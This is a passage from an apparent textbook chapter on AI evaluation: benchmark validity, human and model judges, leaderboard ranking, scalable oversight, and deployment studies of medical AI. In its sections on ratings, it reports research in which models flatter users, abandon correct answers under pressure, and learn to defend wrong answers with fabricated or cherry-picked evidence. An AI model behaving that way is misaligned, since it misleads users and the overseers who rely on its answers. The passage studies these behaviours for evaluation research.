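2. List the assumptions that would make the conclusion follow from the scores.
3. Collect evidence for and against each assumption.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

They distinguish five kinds of validity, each supporting a different kind of claim. The table applies them to a speech recogniser that gets 90% of its test recordings right.

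| Claim | What has to be true | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|
| It will get about 90% of similar recordings right. | The test recordings are numerous, independent samples, and nobody used them to build the model. | Internal |
| It will do about as well on other speech tests. | Accuracy stays stable when the recordings or the scoring method change in reasonable ways. | External |
| It is about 90% accurate at transcribing speech. | The tests cover what people mean by transcribing speech, and the scoring reflects how good a transcript is. | Content |
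| It will be useful for a hospital's letters. | The scoring reflects what mistakes cost the hospital, and the test resembles the hospital's conditions. | Consequential |
| No recogniser could do much better. | People have tried enough kinds of model and recorded all the relevant information. | Auxiliary |

A held-out test is designed to support the claim in the top row. Confusing "fifteen milligrams" with "fifty milligrams" is a far more serious mistake in a hospital than leaving out an "um", but both add the same amount to a plain count of wrong words.

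Freiesleben and Zezulka examine three real cases, starting with ImageNet, and conclude that its error rates do not measure how well models classify images in general. One reason is that every model scored lower on the rebuilt test set. Another is that 120 of the test's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and about a fifth of its images could reasonably have more than one label. The competition also allowed five guesses per image, so for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct, while five plausible guesses that include two other kinds of schnauzer but not the miniature count as a mistake. The evidence does support the weaker claim that models ranking higher on ImageNet tend to be better at classifying other images too.

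Meteorologists carefully chose the tasks in WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, and new data arrive every year. GraphCast, a neural network from 2023, was the first learned model to beat a leading operational forecasting system on several of the benchmark's main measures. This result did not show that an energy company should switch to GraphCast. The standard scores give little weight to rare storms and do not penalise blurry long-range forecasts enough. The tests also used cleaned-up measurements, which a forecaster may not have in time. GraphCast did not estimate the uncertainty of its forecasts, which energy planners need to know. A company that fears blackouts more than spare capacity could write its own score, with a heavier penalty for predicting too much sunshine than too little.

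Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, using years of interviews with more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result was 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. These scores show that the models could not predict the outcomes well from this survey, but not that life events are unpredictable. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families found explanations that the survey had missed, such as strong support from outside the immediate family that helped one child get better grades than predicted.

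For language models, the claims are often broader and the tests match them less well. A benchmark might be meant to measure "reasoning" or "harmlessness", and people disagree about what these words mean. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published at major conferences from 2018 to 2024. Most papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

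One example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The exam is a sensible test for people, since they know the conditions they will take it under. A company that wants a model for engineering calculations needs evidence of how the model handles the numbers its engineers use.

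### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

People who argue about whether benchmarks work often have different uses in mind. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* separates guiding progress, where a score only has to point towards better models, from certifying readiness, where the score itself has to show that a system is good enough. The old ImageNet test was good for guiding progress, since the rebuilt test hardly changed the order of the models, but anyone who had promised a customer the old accuracy would have been wrong.

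Since 1967, evaluators in other fields have called the two uses formative and summative evaluation. Formative evaluation helps people improve something while they are still working on it, and summative evaluation judges the finished product. Koyejo cites interviews with people who had used AI benchmarks or decided against using them. All the interviewees used scores to compare models. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, but people working on products and policy often found them, including some built by their own organisations, inadequate for real decisions.

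The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A developer who misreads a benchmark during development may waste a training run. If a company releases a speech recogniser because it passed a benchmark, and the recogniser then mishears the dose in a prescription, the mistake harms the patient, who had no say in the test. A benchmark therefore needs much stronger evidence behind it to justify a release than to guide development, where even a fairly rough one can be useful.

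Evidence of how a system will behave in use is hardest for regulators to get. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a small pilot before it commits. A regulator usually has to rely on public evidence that developers supply beforehand, or step in after something has gone wrong. Developers will also train towards whatever score the rules require. Medical devices and aircraft already have certificates that regulators accept. For AI systems with open-ended uses, Koyejo writes, we mostly don't yet know how to build such a certificate, because it would have to predict how a system behaves where people use it.

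## Assessment by people where no answer key exists

A tester can compare a transcript with what the speaker said, but a summary of a long contract has no such reference. Two good lawyers would write different summaries, and either might serve the client. The same is true of a translated poem, a reply to "should I lend my brother money?" or an hour of conversation. Nobody can list all the good answers in advance, but people can usually read one and tell whether it is good, so their judgement becomes the test oracle.

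### Scales, rubrics and comparisons

The simplest procedure is a rating scale. A person reads an answer and gives it, say, 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. This is quick, but another person may give the same answer a 3.

A rubric splits the judgement into criteria with points attached, such as two points for stating the notice period and minus one for citing a case that doesn't exist. Experts write the criteria before grading starts, and the assessor then goes through them one by one. In a blind comparison, the assessor instead picks the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which.

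The best procedure is hard to identify because each one amounts to its own definition of quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, avoided this problem by building differences in quality into the answers. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks. For each task, a practising lawyer either scored one answer of each level against an expert rubric or compared the three answers in pairs. Altogether, 51 lawyers took part.

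| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-level answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation. The rubrics rarely separated the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers on a single criterion, both had the same score about three quarters of the time.

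The better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues brought lawyers back to judge 300 pairs in which the weaker answer had been regenerated to be the longer one. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. On that estimate, the lawyers would have picked the higher-level answer about 56% of the time without help from length, close to the result for rubrics. But length may have helped the rubric scores too, and a thorough legal answer often has to be long. Rubrics also have the advantage of showing where an answer lost points.

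### From comparisons to a ranking

To rank many models from such comparisons, testers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A model of strength 3 therefore beats a model of strength 1 in 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of votes. A model of strength 9 would beat the first in 75% of votes and the second in 90%. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. If one model won 750 of 1,000 votes against another, the best-fitting strengths are in a ratio of 3 to 1.

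A model's plain win rate depends on its opponents. The model of strength 3 wins 75% of its votes if it is compared only with the weakest model, but 25% if it is compared only with the strongest. The formula corrects for this and also predicts results for pairs that have never been compared.

Leaderboards usually show strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a gap of 400 points means a tenfold ratio in strength. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%.

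*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the method's assumptions. The votes must be an unbiased sample, and a chain of match-ups must connect every model to every other. Preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of votes. The best fit then gives all three models the same strength and predicts that each of these wins happens in 50% of votes instead of two thirds.

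Even when the assumptions hold, the strengths describe an average over the people who vote and the questions they ask. If novelists replaced programmers on a voting site, the ranking could change without any change in the models, just as the ranking of the two speech recognisers changed from one customer to the other.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who judge the same answer will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

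kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models classify the criteria of a medical rubric as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but all three labeled most of the criteria normative, so chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. Kappa was therefore (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.43, which people usually describe as moderate.

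In Yang and colleagues' study, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The lawyers mostly saw different answers written to the same two levels, which probably lowered the figure. Higher agreement would not have shown that the lawyers were right, because people who always choose the longer answer would also agree perfectly.

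### What people reward

People often choose the longer answer. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Adjusting for style reduced the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 points to 208. This adjustment may remove too much, since a longer answer may contain more of what the person wanted. The experiment also shows why benchmark scores and human ratings can diverge. A model may score higher on a benchmark by reasoning for longer before giving a short final answer, but people may rate it lower because the answer they see is short.

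Flattery also raises ratings, but seemingly only up to a point. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of flattering answers about 9% higher than that of non-flattering ones, and trusted the flattering model more. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to mildly supportive, then fell when the answers became fawning.

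*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares ratings with accuracy more directly. Naveed and Fain gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions and tested each version on standard benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often the model agrees with a view the user has just stated. In another, a simulated user keeps pushing a wrong or alternative answer.

| Version | Agreed with the user's view | Accuracy under pressure |
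|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 398 people each used one of these versions, or a fourth, more mildly flattering version, to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They rated the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the one without special instructions, perhaps because that one already agreed with people so much. But each study had about 50 people per version, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

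Most of these people probably never met the errors in the right-hand column, because they were discussing matters such as a four-day working week, on which a model has few plain facts to get wrong. We therefore can't conclude that they preferred wrong answers. But this is also a weakness of ratings as a test. The version that abandoned the correct answer most of the time was rated about as highly as the ordinary one, because nothing in the conversations exposed the fault.

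Confident wording can hide an error in an answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Training on people's ratings may make this worse. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Wen and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to defend incorrect answers with more convincing evidence, which they had made up or cherry-picked. People approved of more answers, but the models were correct about as often as before.

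### Selective submission to a voting leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that became one of the most influential in the industry. Singh and colleagues studied data from about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published a score only for the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

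Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, just as the best of 1,000 random answer lists scores above 50% on a yes-or-no test. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

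LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It calculated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the bonus disappears as new votes arrive. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024. It also promised to mark a company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

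Singh and colleagues' simulation is weak evidence about the size of the effect. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. Their experiment is more informative. The two copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If 27 identical copies had similar margins, the highest-scoring copy would on average score about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but it can move a model past several others on a crowded leaderboard.

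Most of the gain from testing many versions probably comes from real differences between them. LMArena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the version with the most votes is the best one only if people vote for the better answers. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that one of Meta's Llama 4 entries was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly available version to the site.

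Companies can also train on the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show how people would have voted.

### A rubric written by doctors

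Experts may be harder to impress than casual visitors, but they disagree too. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote the rubrics. To find out how reliably people can apply them, the benchmark's makers also had physicians judge whether particular answers met particular criteria.

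Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. In most cases two physicians had judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. Actual pairs agreed in about 78% of cases, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of a little under 0.4.

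Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the marks, the criterion being applied for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual marking habits, but removing those physicians' votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. They detected no effect of a physician's specialty either, although their method of guessing the specialty was rough.

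The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguously worded, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Test makers could therefore reduce disagreement by filling in missing details, but not by much, since missing information and ambiguous wording account for only about 3% of the variation.

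Disagreement between doctors mostly cancels out in an average over thousands of judgements. It matters more for a single answer, which another doctor might well have judged differently. Averaging would not remove an error that doctors share, however many of them took part. Meeting a rubric also doesn't show that a model makes patients healthier, which takes a trial to measure.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

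A program that passes its tests may still be untidy or hard for others to change. METR's maintainers also judged these qualities when they reviewed solutions that had passed the sometimes faulty tests of SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by AI models and 47 by people, without knowing which were which. Their projects had already accepted all 47 human solutions, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time.

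METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted rate is 34/68 = 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and METR notes that, unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

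FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to turn such judgements into a reusable test. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe it, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Their criteria cover more than correct behaviour:

| Criterion | How the benchmark checks it |
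|---|---|
| The code does what it should | It runs tests, and a language model may adapt them to a solution that uses different names. |
| The model's own tests are useful | It runs them on the old, faulty code, where they have to fail. |
| The change is no bigger than necessary | It checks which files changed and by how much. |
| The code is well written | A language model reviews it against a written instruction. |

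Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails one scores zero. One task required all warnings to go through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function but printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, so the solution failed.

To find weaknesses in a rubric, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, then checks that a good but unusual solution passes. The author also has to write four solutions of different quality and confirm that their scores are spread between 0 and 100%.

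Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more blockers than the previous version and puts more weight on what a maintainer would expect without having to ask, such as fixing the same bug wherever else it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The new standards also changed the ranking, with SWE-2 falling from third (50.0%) to sixth (23.9%) among the eight models listed for both versions.

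Lu and colleagues say that a maintainer would approve any solution that meets the criteria, but they do not report how often a second maintainer of the same project agrees with the first. METR's 68% suggests that maintainers would often disagree. Disagreement matters more for blockers than for other criteria, because one debatable blocker can reduce a good score to zero.

### Models as judges

Expert judgement is expensive. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study spent 242 hours on it, time the researchers value at about $48,500. Many testers therefore have a language model do the grading, as in HealthBench and FrontierCode.

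On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another. Its macro-F1 score is 0.709. F1 measures how well a grader picks out the cases with a given label, penalizing both missed cases and wrongly included ones. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also uses macro-F1 because macro-F1 gives both labels equal weight. A grader that marked everything as met would agree with HealthBench's physicians 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

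Other results are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion, since a model that can spot missing facts may fail to spot unsafe advice. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's ranking of the answers correlated with the lawyers' ranking at 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.611 and 0.242, so a more capable model does not always agree more closely with experts.

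*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements. On one benchmark, correcting for chance lowered their agreement by 34 to 41 points. A judge's rank could change by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another. Two judges in commercial use gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but those verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first. A tester could detect this bias by swapping the order of the answers, but not by repeating the question.

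The evidence that model judges prefer longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no such preference. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with people in 419 cases, and in 248 of them it chose the longer answer while people preferred the shorter one. The bias probably varies with the judge and its instructions. For style, such as headings and bullet points, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports biases from 0.10 to 0.76, depending on the judge. Flattery may sway models more than people. In one experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), model judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, and people about 50%.

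A judge is itself a learned model, so its accuracy depends on the distribution of answers it judges. A judge that matched doctors on last year's answers may do worse on answers from a new model with a different style, and only more human judgements can show whether it does. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a judge's agreement with people's ratings means little if those ratings are unreliable.

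Testers can combine a model judge's verdicts with a smaller number of human judgements. Stanford AIMS Lab, in a textbook on measuring AI, calls this prediction-powered inference. In an invented example, a model judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers, and doctors also check a random 500 of them. Among those 500, the judge approved 10% that the doctors rejected and rejected 2% that the doctors approved. The tester subtracts the difference of 8 points and estimates that 72% of the answers are acceptable, with a margin of about 3.1 points. The doctors' 500 judgements alone would give a margin of 3.9 points, and doctors would have to check about 830 answers to match the smaller margin without the judge. The judge saves the doctors some work but cannot replace them, because the 8-point correction depends on their judgements.

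### When models know more than their assessors

All these methods rely on people to recognise a good answer. That becomes harder as models take on work that few people could do themselves. A mathematician can use Lean to check a proof, but no comparable tool exists for a legal strategy or a treatment plan.

Stanford AIMS Lab names three proposals:

- In AI-assisted evaluation, a second model points out possible faults in an answer, and a person checks them.
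- In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person decides between them.
- In recursive reward modelling, people use models they have already assessed to help them assess more capable ones.

All three rest on the hope that confirming a fault is easier than finding it, just as multiplying two factors is easier than finding them. This hope has some practical support. While auditing tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition ran an AI agent that found a security flaw in code from one of the open-source projects. A person then confirmed the flaw, and the company reported it. But this single success doesn't show how many faults such an agent misses.

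The case for debate is mostly theoretical. Canetti and colleagues' protocol with two competing provers works if one prover is honest and the researcher can look up the true answer to a disputed point. In an argument about legal strategy, there may be nothing to look up, and the person has to decide which side is more convincing. Wen and colleagues found that their models had learned to make wrong answers more convincing, which is a reason for caution.

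Stanford AIMS Lab describes the reliability, validity and possible biases of all three proposals as "largely uncharacterized". Researchers can measure these by giving assessors questions that only the researchers can answer, and counting how often each proposal helps the assessors reach the right answer. This requires questions with known answers, so researchers must assume that the results carry over to questions nobody can answer.

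## Testing models in use

A call centre can find out how a speech recogniser handles its calls by running it on them. Those calls come from the right distribution, which nobody can guarantee for a test set collected elsewhere. Using a model also shows what people do with its output. A doctor may ignore a correct warning, and a nurse may have no time to retake a photograph that the model rejects as blurred. But mistakes in use can hurt people, so careful developers begin with trials in which a mistake does little harm.

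### From silent running to monitoring

Carnegie Mellon University's *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of course slides, lists monitoring, A/B tests and canary releases as ways of testing in production. Many developers run the model silently before any of these, which gives a sequence of four steps:

1. In silent running, or shadow mode, the new recogniser transcribes every call, but the staff see only the old system's transcripts.
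2. In a canary release, a small share of calls goes to the new system for real.
3. In a randomised comparison, or A/B test, chance decides which calls go to which system, and the company compares the results.
4. In monitoring, the company keeps checking samples after everyone has switched.

Silent running provides test recordings that are new to the model and typical of its work, though people still have to transcribe a sample of them correctly. Because the staff don't see the model's transcripts during silent running, it cannot show how they will react to them.

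A canary release exposes faults in everything around the model while few people depend on the new system. If the system freezes on one call in 50 and gets 100 of the day's 10,000 calls, there is an 87% chance that at least one call freezes on the first day. On average, two callers are affected, compared with 200 in a full release.

Some faults appear only under a real workload. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda tested its AI assistant extensively before giving it to half of its clinicians. Staff found only by watching those clinicians at work that many simultaneous requests slowed the assistant so much that its advice came too late. Engineers then rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average.

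If a company switches every call to a new recogniser in January and complaints fall, the recogniser may be better, or callers may have had less to complain about that month. Randomisation helps separate these explanations. When chance decides who gets the new recogniser, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had adequately tested it.

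In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 past stays at their own hospital, comparing its scores with what had happened to the patients. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

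Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alarm set at a score of 6 or more, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so about 12% of the alerts were right. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 843 cases, so the model gave about one useful warning for every 38 stays flagged.

The two AUC figures differ largely because Epic and the researchers defined the task differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it to when a clinician intervened. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients doctors were already treating. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded predictions made after doctors had acted. Singh doesn't call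 Epic's analysis wrong, and "predict sepsis" doesn't specify what counts as sepsis or how early a prediction must be to be useful.

According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside tests of the model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Even a weak predictor may help if it prompts people to act. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomised 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, to test a sepsis alert that ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies as Epic's. The alert appeared in the patient's record and went to a pharmacist for one group, and was silenced for the other. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 without, and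 patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial covered a single emergency department, and the pharmacist may have contributed as much as the model.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version raised the alerts while the old one ran silently. It did better than the old version everywhere, but not equally well everywhere:

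| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught far fewer cases than it wanted. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. The figures also leave out people who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. These people made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

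By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

By contrast, Google's model for diabetic eye disease was accurate but was used in a difficult workplace. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. In principle, the model could give a result in ten minutes, and its accuracy in the laboratory was more than 90%.

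Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) describes the results. To protect its accuracy, the system rejected poor photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and more than a fifth of the images were rejected. Those patients were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

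Accuracy on the accepted photographs does not reflect this problem. If the system rejects 21 of every 100 photographs and gets 90% of the others right, about 71 of every 100 patients get a correct answer that day. Developers who test on stored images may have removed the blurred ones beforehand.

Google's team began working with local staff on new procedures. A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), confirmed that the model itself worked in Thailand. It followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, and specialists also read every photograph as a precaution. The model found 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight and the specialists found 84.8%, and their false alarm rates were almost the same. The study excluded patients if either eye could not be photographed, so it is better evidence of how accurately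 the model reads photographs than of how many patients the service can screen.

The same system has since screened more than 600,000 people in southern India, where the hospitals and Google monitored it after release. About once a quarter, they drew a random sample of around 400 images from all the sites using it, and three eye doctors graded each image. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,537 of these images from 45 sites. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and rated the other four as moderate, which still meant a referral. The study included only images on which all three doctors reached agreement, which may have excluded some of the hardest images.

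Rejected photographs were still a problem. The system judged 20.9% of photographs unusable, while doctors judged 13.1% unusable. For patients over 60, the system rejected about a third of photographs.

A sample of this size is also slow to reveal a decline. The 4,537 images contained 146 severe cases, or about eight per quarter. If the system's detection rate fell to 90%, there would still be a 43% chance that it caught all eight in the next quarter. Such a decline is possible because a retinal model's accuracy can change with a new type of camera, a change in the patients or an update to the model.

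### Fewer errors but no clear gain for patients

Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for optional advice, and a red warning that the clinician has to acknowledge. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship.

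Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the assistant then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. For every 18 visits, roughly one fewer had a diagnostic error.

The model alone was not enough to produce this result. In the first month, clinicians with the assistant left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't see the warnings. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and telling them how they ranked against their colleagues. The doctors saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may have been better note-taking. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

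At follow-up, 3.8% of patients treated with the assistant and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics in 2025, with patient outcomes as the main measure. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers instead of individual patients, because an officer who had seen the advice for one patient could not forget it when treating the next. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

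| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 | 94 |
| Failure rate | 2.17% | 2.02% |

The difference is 0.15 percentage points in favour of working without the assistant. To see how much of this could be luck, we can calculate the standard error of the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ patients:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

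This gives 0.30 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.58. On this simple calculation, the assistant could do anything from preventing about four failures per 1,000 patients to causing about seven.

The calculation assumes that patients are independent and doesn't account for which clinic treated them. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If clinics have different failure rates, such imbalances can reverse a comparison. Suppose the assistant cuts failures from 4% to 3% in a clinic with difficult cases and from 1% to 0.5% in an easier one. If the difficult clinic treats 800 of 1,000 patients with the assistant but only 200 of 1,000 without it, there are 25 failures with the assistant and 16 without.

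When Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, their estimate changed from more failures to about five fewer per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Neither estimate shows a clear effect.

The assistant did improve the records. Experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the assistant. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered about 92% safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases.

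One reason no clear benefit appeared is that about 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure anyway, which left little to improve. A study would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, even if the patients were all independent. Epocrates puts the number needed to detect a modest gain at more than 100,000. An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri credits the assistant with prompting a referral for a child who "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

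### Hurricane forecasts and actual storms

Weather forecasters learn within days how accurate a forecast was. They publish each forecast before the storm arrives, so nobody can have trained a model on the outcome, and they can compare every model on the same storms.

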